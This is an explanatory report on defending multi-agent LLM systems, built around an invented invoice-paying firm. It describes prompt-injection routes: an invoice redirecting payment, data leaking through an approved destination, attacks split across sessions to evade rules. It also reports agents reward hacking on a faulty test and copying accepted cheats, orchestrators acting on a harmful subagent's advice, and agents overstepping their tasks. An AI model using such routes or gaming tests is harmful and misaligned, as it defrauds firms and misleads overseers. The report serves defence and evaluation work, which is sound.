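Stricter checks on tool calls block most attacks, but not all. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared several versions of the software that does this checking. They wrote 33 variants of forbidden calls, using tricks such as adding a second recipient to an email. A plain list of allowed tools let 27 through, while the strictest version, which tied each call to the user's task and tracked confidential data, let 1 through.

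Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker with complete control of the model. Against the strictest version of their defence, the attacker never managed a severe action, such as running a command or changing a machine's settings, but still achieved something unauthorised in 23.1% of runs. It did this through permitted actions with harmful content, such as a report with a false statement or an email with a phishing link. They conclude that further checks on the details of a call can't eliminate such actions.

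They rate the remaining harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but they score the tools used without considering the content. Writing a file scores 3 whether the file contains a harmless note or a false bank account number. The same kind of attack could cost the invented firm the full value of an invoice.

One reply is to check where each detail of an action came from. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the invented firm's, in which the user names account B for a payment but a line in the invoice redirects the money to account C. Under the paper's rule, the agent may take the sum from the invoice, but only the user can choose who receives it. More generally, the user or the firm must authorise the operation and its target, while outside text may supply the other details.

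Yan and colleagues' system learns from examples which actions to allow, so it can make mistakes. For payments, the firm can instead enforce the rule with ordinary software. The payment service takes the account number from the supplier's record, which none of the three subagents can edit, and ignores any number in the agent's request. When a supplier changes banks, the clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file before updating the record. This stops the theft described above, although a dishonest supplier could still inflate the amount by as much as the ledger agent's comparison allows.

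The firm can also ask a person to approve actions an agent takes after reading outside text. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, software marked a run as tainted once the agent had read untrusted content, and even mild actions then needed approval. This cut the attacker's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%. Requiring approval only for severe actions made no difference, because the enforcement point had already blocked all of them. Human approval without an enforcement point failed completely, since the attacker could keep asking until the reviewer let a bad request through.

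These simulations modeled the reviewer as a formula that caught 90% of bad requests at first and fewer as simulated fatigue increased, so the percentages depend on that assumption. The method is also less suited to some jobs, such as paying invoices. Every invoice comes from outside the firm, so every invoice run would be tainted and the clerk would have to review every payment.

### Permitted actions combined into a forbidden result

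Some permissions are harmful only in combination, such as reading confidential documents and sending email. For these, Muruaga proposes composition closure, a rule about which types of action may occur together in one session. The firm lists the forbidden pairs in advance, as the X in an agent's scope. Software outside the model records each type of action used in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. If "read confidential" and "send outside" form such a pair, an agent that has done one can't do the other until the session ends.

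An attacker may try to avoid the forbidden pairs by adding a step. For example, an agent could read a document, copy its contents into a new file and send that file to a colleague's account. Muruaga's software can therefore also forbid longer sequences, which it detects even when the agent takes other actions between the steps.

The composition soundness theorem assumes that every outcome the firm wants to prevent requires some particular pair of action types. If X contains at least one required pair for each of these outcomes, no series of permitted actions can produce any of them. Any series that produced one would have to include both halves of a pair in X, but the software would have refused the second half because the first was already in the record.

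The theorem has three conditions:

- The list X is complete, so it covers every outcome the firm wants to prevent.
- The software checks requests one at a time. Otherwise two subagents could each request half of a pair at the same moment, and neither check would find the other half in the record.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.

The mail reader exposes a practical difficulty. Its job is to read messages and reply to people outside the firm, so a ban on that pair would stop its work. Muruaga lets the firm declare before the session starts that a task needs both actions, which lifts the ban. The rules in force are then

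X_eff = X \ O

where O is the set of pairs that the declared task needs. The theorem still holds for X_eff, but it no longer protects against an outcome that only the lifted pair would have blocked, so the mail reader can again send one supplier's message to another. Finer action types would help. If "send a standard acknowledgement" were a separate type, the firm could allow it and keep the ban on free-text replies.

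Composition closure can't stop the false payment either without also blocking every genuine one, because it would have to ban opening an email and releasing a transfer in the same run.

To test the rules without relying on a model to fall for an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's run, just after its first legitimate call. This test covered 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. Muruaga also checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool in 1,054 prepared cases from InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injection attacks.

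| Attack | Test | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending out data or money) | AgentDojo | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar events | AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Data theft | InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm | InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |

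Composition closure provided most of the protection against exfiltration and data theft, which need at least two steps. The gains against destruction and manipulation came from a different check that compares each action with the task declared at the start. The direct-harm attacks that got through needed only one permitted action, so no rule about combinations of actions could catch them.

Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded despite the rules, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. The other 4 deleted files, which worked because nobody had listed reading and deleting as a forbidden pair. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the InjecAgent rules, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

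Wrong labels have a similar effect. On a third test, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two tools for exporting data were labeled "write" instead of "send outside". The lists are short enough for a firm to review by hand, with 3 to 9 pairs for each setting, but the theorem can't be used to find an outcome the firm left out.

Muruaga also acknowledges that an attacker can split an attack across sessions, reading the data in one and sending it in another. Of 24 attack variants written to defeat the rules, only this one succeeded. Closing this gap conflicts with the advice to keep sessions separate. Using one session per invoice stops a hostile invoice from affecting the next, but each new session starts with an empty record of past actions. Preventing the attack would require a lasting record that links actions across sessions.

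The threat model assumes that the attacker controls one agent. Muruaga argues that the theorem still holds within a session when the attacker controls several. This is right as long as the whole chain shares one record of past actions. Two compromised agents in different sessions could still divide the work, with one reading and the other sending. The tests inserted each attack into a single agent, so they don't measure this case.

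### Data that leaves through an approved destination

Anthropic's two incidents involved different boundaries. In the phishing exercise, Claude Code sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outsider in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing prevented the agent from reading the credentials file or blocked the outgoing connection. The request came in an ordinary "can you run this for me?" email to the employee, and Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. The fix therefore has to be a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone judging the request.

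Anthropic's staff created a new risk when they discussed the working prompt by posting it in Slack, the company's chat service, which some internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, they added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

A list of approved addresses would have stopped the phishing attack, but it didn't stop the attack on Claude Cowork. The virtual machine held, but the filter let the documents through to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic used to treat its list as a filter on destinations and now treats each entry as a "capability grant". Approving an address also approves everything an agent can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. The repaired proxy requires the session's own token and blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's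 behalf.

The mail reader's approved destinations include anyone who sends an invoice, so an attacker can become one by emailing an invoice. Checks on the address and the mail reader's token would both pass, but the firm can still restrict the content of the reply. If the mail service accepts only a template with an invoice number and one of five statuses, the mail reader can't paste another supplier's message into it. It can leak only the few bits that the choice of number and status can carry. Lampson suggested the same remedy for the bill in 1973.

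Such leaks are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that a successful theft appears in the log only as an authorised call. Strong isolation can make detection harder, because the virtual machine that confines Cowork also keeps out the security software companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs later, but Anthropic says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

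### Reports that gain trust along the way

The orchestrator might flag a strange email if it read the email itself, but it receives only a tidy report from its own mail reader, with a supplier, an amount, a date and an account number. Jing and colleagues attribute the failure to one agent trusting another's message by default. In tests for *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model carried out a harmful request when another agent made it.

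A second opinion often doesn't stop an orchestrator from acting on harmful advice. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators 1,890 tasks and four subagents for each, one of which had a harmful goal. When another subagent contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average across 16 combinations of model and framework, and the lowest rate was 48.0%.

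Mao and colleagues looked more closely at eight of these systems in tests where the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents. When one subagent recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action, and in 56.5% when the correction came later. The 72.0% figure is not a rate of damage, and some of the systems that most often acted on contradicted advice ended with the least harm.

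A subagent can still cause harm after proving its identity. Mao and colleagues gave the orchestrator labels describing each subagent's model, then tested a version in which the labels were certified as genuine. Certification increased the final harm in all three frameworks they tested, though only slightly in one, apparently because it made a harmful subagent more credible. Hiding the labels and forcing a check before each action improved many other measures, but each reduced the final harm in only one of the three frameworks. Separate credentials have the same limitation, because a compromised mail-reading agent can still prove its identity.

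A warning can also be lost as models pass a claim along, even without an attacker. Hu (2026) tested this in *Silence Is Endorsement*, using claims that a risky action was authorised, each marked "unverified". One model summarised the claim, another compressed it into a memory note, and a third decided whether to approve the action. When the third model saw the original mark, it approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions, depending on the model. After the summary and the memory note, it approved 57% to 81%.

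Memory notes were the weakest point. Between 36% and 90% of them presented an unverified claim as fact, depending on the model that wrote them. A stronger summariser only partly fixed this. It kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases, but the approving model still approved between 43% and 48% of risky actions, often because the summary moved the caveat away from the claim. Telling the approving model to reject unverified claims worked for some models but made others refuse legitimate requests. The models in this chain had at most 14 billion parameters, and the test included only 40 risky actions, so the exact rates may not apply to larger systems. In a simpler test without the chain, two hosted models also approved far more actions when claims were no longer marked as unverified.

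Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, but didn't build such a system. In the invented firm, ordinary software could add two fields to the account number, "source: incoming email" and "verified: no". The payment service would block the transfer until someone outside the chain changed the second field. The check would still work if an agent rewrote the sentence around the number.

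This requires the software to recognise the number when it reappears. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records which earlier result, or which part of the user's request, supplied each detail of a tool call. If a detail has passed through two or more untrusted sources in a row, the system treats that as a sign of a disguised injection. An account number is fairly easy to follow because agents copy it unchanged, but other details are harder. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that software that monitors only tool calls and their results can't observe how a model turned untrusted text into a new value. Whether anyone can track this without access to the model's internals is an open question.

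### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another even when nobody is attacking them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed, and instructed it not to use any trick to pass the test and to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass.

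Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

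Rejecting a cheat made other agents less likely to copy it, but still showed them a method that worked. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. In cases where a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating spread more slowly when honest agents posted warnings. Three rounds after it first appeared, 12% of agents were cheating in those networks, compared with 30% where honest agents stayed silent. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the system had labelled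 the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments don't show how often such cheating happens in working systems, because they cover one kind of task and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Limits on permissions would have changed very little here. GPT-5.6 Luna's agents had the same five tools whether they worked alone or in teams, each worked in a private copy of the task, and they could cheat just by submitting code, which they were allowed to do. Neither a narrower credential nor a cap on subagents would have prevented the cheating. Cutting off the first agent that cheated would have left its code in the record for others to read.

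Separate sessions did reduce cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. If a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record.

The remaining protection has to come from controlling what the shared record contains. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. The invented firm's ledger is a similar record, since it shows the ledger agent how earlier invoices were handled. If it contains approvals without a matching order, the firm should correct those entries as well as restart the agent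 that made them, because the next ledger agent may take them as examples.

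## How much usefulness do the limits cost?

In the most detailed test so far, strict rules cut the share of tasks an agent completed from about 84% to 70%. The limits also add delay, expense and setup work, and make it harder to see what the agents are doing. The software checks take almost no time, although waiting for a person's approval can take longer than the job itself. The effect of withholding context is harder to estimate. A subagent that starts without its parent's conversation is safer from whatever the parent has read, but it may lack a fact it needs.

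### Tasks that fail

Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo with and without the rules on scope, budgets and combinations of actions. The test used 949 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with a planted attack, and counted how often the agent finished the user's task. These are averages over three runs:

| Setting | Pairs | No rules | Strict rules | Rules with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
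| Office work | 560 | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 144 | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel booking | 140 | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 105 | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all the pairs, the strict rules lowered completion by 13.9 percentage points. Under these rules, an action that needs a person's approval fails. In the last column, a simulated person approves every action that lacks only approval, which reduces the loss to 8.6 points. The remaining loss comes from rules that an approver can't waive, such as a ban on a combination of actions. The simulated person answers instantly, so the figure leaves out the time a real person would take.

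The loss varies widely between settings. With approval, task completion didn't fall in travel booking but still fell by 13.0 points in Slack, although the Slack results also varied most between runs. In banking, the closest match to the invented firm's invoice job, it fell by 18.8 points under the strict rules, more than a quarter of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. But in Muruaga's separate attack tests, the rules blocked every attempt to send out data or money.

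Muruaga corrected software faults and unworkable rules before the final runs. A firm writing its first set of rules would probably lose more tasks until it had fixed similar problems.

Muruaga also tested Progent, another system that enforces rules on an agent's tool calls, using handwritten rules and the same model. Neither system let an attack through. Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for Muruaga's system with approval. The weighted difference was 1.6 points in Progent's favour, within the 2-point margin Muruaga had set in advance for calling the systems equivalent. This suggests the loss of usefulness isn't specific to one design. However, Muruaga ran the tests of both systems and used an older version of Progent.

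Some defences cause far fewer tasks to fail. Hempel and colleagues' staging system caused almost none to fail, because it held doubtful changes for later review instead of refusing them. A firm can therefore recover some usefulness by delaying the decision on a doubtful action, if it can hold back or undo that action.

### Milliseconds for software, minutes for people

Checking each action adds little time compared with running the model. Muruaga's software typically takes 0.05 milliseconds to decide on an action, and 99% of decisions take no more than 0.24 milliseconds. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built is faster, partly because it checks less. It takes about 2.6 microseconds per decision and 5.4 to issue a narrower token to a subagent. A model usually takes between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds to respond. If a job needs 100 tool calls and the model takes one second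 for each, the model takes 100 seconds in total, while Muruaga's checks add at most about 24 milliseconds and the broker's add about a quarter of a millisecond.

Both teams timed code running on a single computer. Muruaga's figures exclude network traffic, fetching rules from another machine and writing the log to storage, and a large firm would probably need all of these. The figures were also measured on an idle computer. With other programs running, the 99% figure rose to 0.35–0.43 milliseconds.

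Requests in a delegation chain have to queue, because Muruaga's guarantee about forbidden combinations requires the software to check them one at a time. If each check took 10 milliseconds including network traffic, and 20 subagents made requests at the same moment, the last would wait 200 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the model's own response time. A log outage would be much worse, because the software refuses every agent's actions when it can't reach the log.

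Human approval is by far the slowest check. A clerk who takes five minutes to approve a transfer adds more delay than a million of Muruaga's software checks.

Separate sessions also take time to start. The system has to launch a container or virtual machine and process the new subagent's instructions before the subagent can produce its first word. *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes a way to shorten this wait by processing the instructions in pieces while the main agent is still writing them. Copying the main agent's whole conversation to the subagent can be quicker, because the system can reuse its earlier processing of that text. This gives developers a reason to copy the conversation, even though doing so also passes any hostile text in it to the subagent.

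### Writing the rules

Muruaga needed between 5 and 15 rules about combinations of actions for each AgentDojo setting:

| Setting | Tools | Action types | Forbidden pairs | Forbidden longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 32 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Banking | 13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Slack | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The number of rules depends more on the outcomes the firm wants to prevent than on the number of tools. Travel booking has more than twice as many tools as banking but needs one fewer rule. This helps a firm that keeps adding tools, although someone still has to assign each new tool to the right action type. Each setting also needs a list of resources and keywords that help the software recognise the user's task.

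Muruaga doesn't report how long this took. Writing a dozen rules is quick, but checking that the list is complete is harder. In the earlier tests, a single missing pair let many data-theft attacks through. Muruaga acknowledges that two security teams might write different lists for the same business.

A firm can introduce the limits in stages. Muruaga suggests enforcing the bans on combinations from the first day, while the check that compares each action with the declared task at first only logs the actions it would refuse. Once the firm has seen which of those actions were legitimate, it can correct the rules and start enforcing them.

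### The dispute over sharing context

In June 2025, two AI companies gave seemingly opposite advice on how much a subagent should know. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its Walden Yan published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the essay's two principles. The first is to share the full record of an agent's work, not only individual messages. The second is that every action contains unstated decisions, which can conflict when agents work separately. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost.

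The invented firm could easily have this problem. Suppose the clerk tells the orchestrator that the firm is disputing one supplier's delivery and will pay only half. The orchestrator leaves this out of its instructions to the ledger agent. The ledger agent finds a matching order and approves the full amount, even though every agent has done its job correctly with the information it had.

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent sends out subagents that search in parallel, each in its own context. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* explains that the subagents condense what they find and pass on the most important parts. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* reports that the system, with Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 searching, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research tasks.

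Much of that gain may have come from doing more work, so it doesn't show that isolation itself helps. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The two companies also had different jobs in mind. Research divides into separate searches, but ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that the design is less suited to tightly connected work such as coding.

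Cognition has since partly changed its position. Ten months after the essay, Yan described several multi-agent arrangements that the company uses in Devin. In all of them, according to gu-log's *multi-agent* page, one agent makes all the changes while others contribute only ideas. One helper reviews code from a clean context and finds about two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Security engineers should like this arrangement too, because only one agent needs permission to change anything.

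### Does dividing the work help at all?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four ways of organising several. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and design with the same tools, the same prompts and matched limits on computing. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score:

| Task | Single agent's score | Worst multi-agent design | Best multi-agent design |
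|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Business software | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

The average change was −0.3%, but the results differed greatly between financial analysis and planning. In the financial tasks, subagents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time, and an orchestrator combined the results. The planning task was to make an object in Minecraft, which takes only a few steps in a fixed order. The multi-agent systems gave the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, and used much of their limited budget on messages.

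In the invoice job, the twenty invoices are largely independent, so several agents could process them at once, but each invoice goes through its steps in order. The firm splits each invoice among three agents because separate agents can have separate permissions. The split probably doesn't make the work better or faster.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table has exceptions in both directions. One multi-agent design improved results on the business tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and another did badly on command-line work, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Today's models pass 45% on more tasks, so there would be less to gain from dividing those tasks among agents.

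Other comparisons had similar results. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, single agents did as well or better. Their explanation is that a summary can't contain more information about a source than the source itself, so each message between agents can lose information about the source but can't add any. They expect multi-agent systems to catch up when a single agent uses a long context badly. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents working as equals did worse than one agent given both tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

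These studies measure the usefulness lost by dividing work among agents, which is different from the usefulness lost by restricting them. A firm that already uses a delegation chain has taken the first loss, and giving each agent separate credentials adds little to it. Replacing one capable agent with three restricted ones causes both losses.

### Fresh, full or selected context

A few experiments keep the division of work fixed and change only what the subagents know. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three options on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Subagents scored 86% with only their instructions, 84% with the orchestrator's whole context, and 96% with a selection made by the orchestrator. The first two results differ by one task, while subagents given the selection completed five or six more tasks than the others. Subagents with only instructions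 lacked clues from earlier steps, and full context often brought in irrelevant material.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, looked at what happens when inherited context is out of date. They gave small Qwen3 models questions such as which category has the highest total in a list of transactions. Every subagent received enough evidence to work out the answer. Some also received the parent's correct conclusion, and others received the correct conclusion together with 32 copies of an earlier, wrong one. Their results give these accuracies:

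| Model size (parameters) | Evidence only | Evidence and correct conclusion | The same with 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse when given everything than when given only the evidence. The two largest models did well with everything, but only because they could compare the old conclusion with the new one. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct conclusion and left the outdated copies, these models gave the outdated answer at least 90% of the time, even though the evidence they had was enough to correct it.

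The middle column is an upper limit, because the experimenters knew which conclusion was correct, while a real orchestrator would have to judge. Thirty-two copies is also an extreme number, and all of these models are far smaller than the ones firms use for important work. However, selected context also beat full context on two sets of ordinary questions, by 10.4 and 6.8 points.

In both experiments, agents completed more tasks under roughly the arrangement that Cai and colleagues proposed for security, in which each subagent gets only the parts of the parent's memory that its role requires. However, Ruan and colleagues let the orchestrator choose those parts, and a compromised orchestrator would choose whatever the attacker wanted.

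The effect of limiting reports sent back up the chain is harder to judge. *RobotUse* (2026) describes a system that controls robots through subagents, which return short reports that leave out their failed attempts. The system succeeded in 45.0% of 120 trials, compared with 40.8% for one agent that did everything in a single conversation. The difference is only five trials, so the safest conclusion is that the short reports did no harm.

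*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) found the opposite in a system that proves programs correct. An orchestrator running GPT-5.4 solved 81.8% of the problems when it kept its subagents' full transcripts, 14 percentage points more than when it received short reports. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the gain was 0.3 points. The full-transcript and short-report versions also had different turn limits, so the transcripts may not explain the whole gain. But the result fits the argument in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) that stronger models benefit less from condensed messages because they can already find what matters in a cluttered context. If that holds, limiting the mail reader's report to a few fixed fields will reduce usefulness more as orchestrators improve.

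Current products let developers, and sometimes the model, choose how much a subagent inherits. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that an ordinary subagent starts without the parent's conversation, while a "fork" inherits both the conversation and the parent's tools. In one mode, Claude can start a fork by itself unless a permission rule prevents it. A user who asks for an independent check may then get it from a fork that has inherited the conversation that produced the work.

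### What the extra agents add to the bill

In Kim and colleagues' tests, an orchestrator with several subagents, like the one in the invented firm, used 285% more tokens than a single agent. Subagents that worked without communicating used 58% more than a single agent, and an orchestrator whose subagents could also talk to one another used 515% more.

Spending more can improve results. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, a single agent running Gemini 3 Flash solved 49% of the GAIA tasks at 7 cents per task, while an orchestrator with subagents, all running the same model, solved 80% at 79 cents. Switching the subagents to DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered the cost to 14 cents, and the system still solved 68%. Such a switch can also affect security, which depends on the model that reads the hostile text.

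Isolation can also be cheaper. In *RobotUse*, the single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens as the system with subagents and cost 2.4 times as much, because it had to reread every failed attempt. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) found that giving one agent a whole written procedure cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as having software guide it step by step. But the agent with the whole procedure gave better service, and its most expensive conversations cost only about 22 cents.

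### Permission prompts and virtual machines

Anthropic has the best evidence from working products. Claude Code originally asked for the user's permission before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic reports that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Most requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful requests users approved.

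Running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside the sandbox. Anthropic gives no figure for how many more tasks people finished.

Anthropic later added an automatic mode, in which a model approves or refuses commands. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, so it reduces the agent's usefulness very little, but it also lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic doubts that this way of supervising will work as well with many agents, because a person can't follow them all closely enough to notice when one strays from its task.

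The virtual machine in Claude Cowork, the version for office workers, caused more practical trouble. When it failed to start, the product was unusable and users had nothing to help them diagnose the fault, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine. Anthropic thinks this change had little effect on security. Local tool servers inside the virtual machine were harder to audit and could break when it changed, and some needed a database or other program on the user's own computer. Anthropic moved these servers out too, which made the product more useful but removed a real restriction.

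The virtual machine also prevented customers' security teams from watching Claude's activity in real time. Some companies have to show that they monitor every computer, and logs that arrive later may not satisfy that requirement.

### Less breadth or more autonomy?

Critics of tight limits can point to Anthropic's experience. A year before its May 2026 account, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants such access routinely and says this makes its developers more productive. It also admits that the claude.ai container, its safest design, greatly limits what Claude can do. The tasks lost in Muruaga's tests are smaller examples of the same problem.

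Defenders of firm boundaries reply that the realistic alternative is constant supervision. Mehta and Agarwal, the Microsoft engineers who described Azure SRE Agent, argue that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system. They reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences and limit the agent's environment so that it can do more of the rest alone. Anthropic makes the same case. It offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, and notes that a firm can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data.

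Which side is right depends on what the firm would do without the limits. The limits can only reduce usefulness if the firm would otherwise give an agent broad access and leave it unsupervised, but they can add a good deal if it would otherwise make someone approve each step or not use the agent at all. The 84% reduction in prompts supports the defenders for work that fits inside a sandbox. It is much weaker evidence for paying invoices, where the important action has to happen outside the sandbox. The invented firm could safely let its agents read, compare and prepare payments overnight, but the clerk would still have many transfers to approve in the morning.

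### What nobody has measured on a whole chain

Nobody appears to have compared how a complete delegation chain performs on real work with all four limits on and with all four off. Muruaga measured task completion for a single agent, and the tests on longer chains checked only the software's decisions.

Losses in usefulness could build up along a chain. If each of three subagents had an independent 10% chance of a refusal that ruined the job, about 27% of jobs would fail (1 − 0.9³). The true figure could be much lower, because a subagent with a small task needs fewer permissions and an orchestrator can try another approach after a refusal. It could also be higher if the orchestrator responded to refusals by starting more subagents and used up its budget.

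It is also unknown how much time people would spend writing rules and answering approval requests from several agents at once. The Salesloft case shows that an overly broad cut-off can disrupt work for about ten days, but nobody has measured how often false alarms would lead monitors to cut off or restrict a healthy agent. Caps on fan-out could slow legitimate jobs that divide well, and the available tests of token budgets used fixed subtasks. Resetting memory slowly adds to the work lost, as agents keep having to rediscover what they had already learned.

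A firm could measure most of this by replaying last month's invoices on copies of its systems, once with the limits and once without. For each run, it would need to record the number of unfinished invoices, the cost of the tokens and the minutes the clerk spent on approvals.
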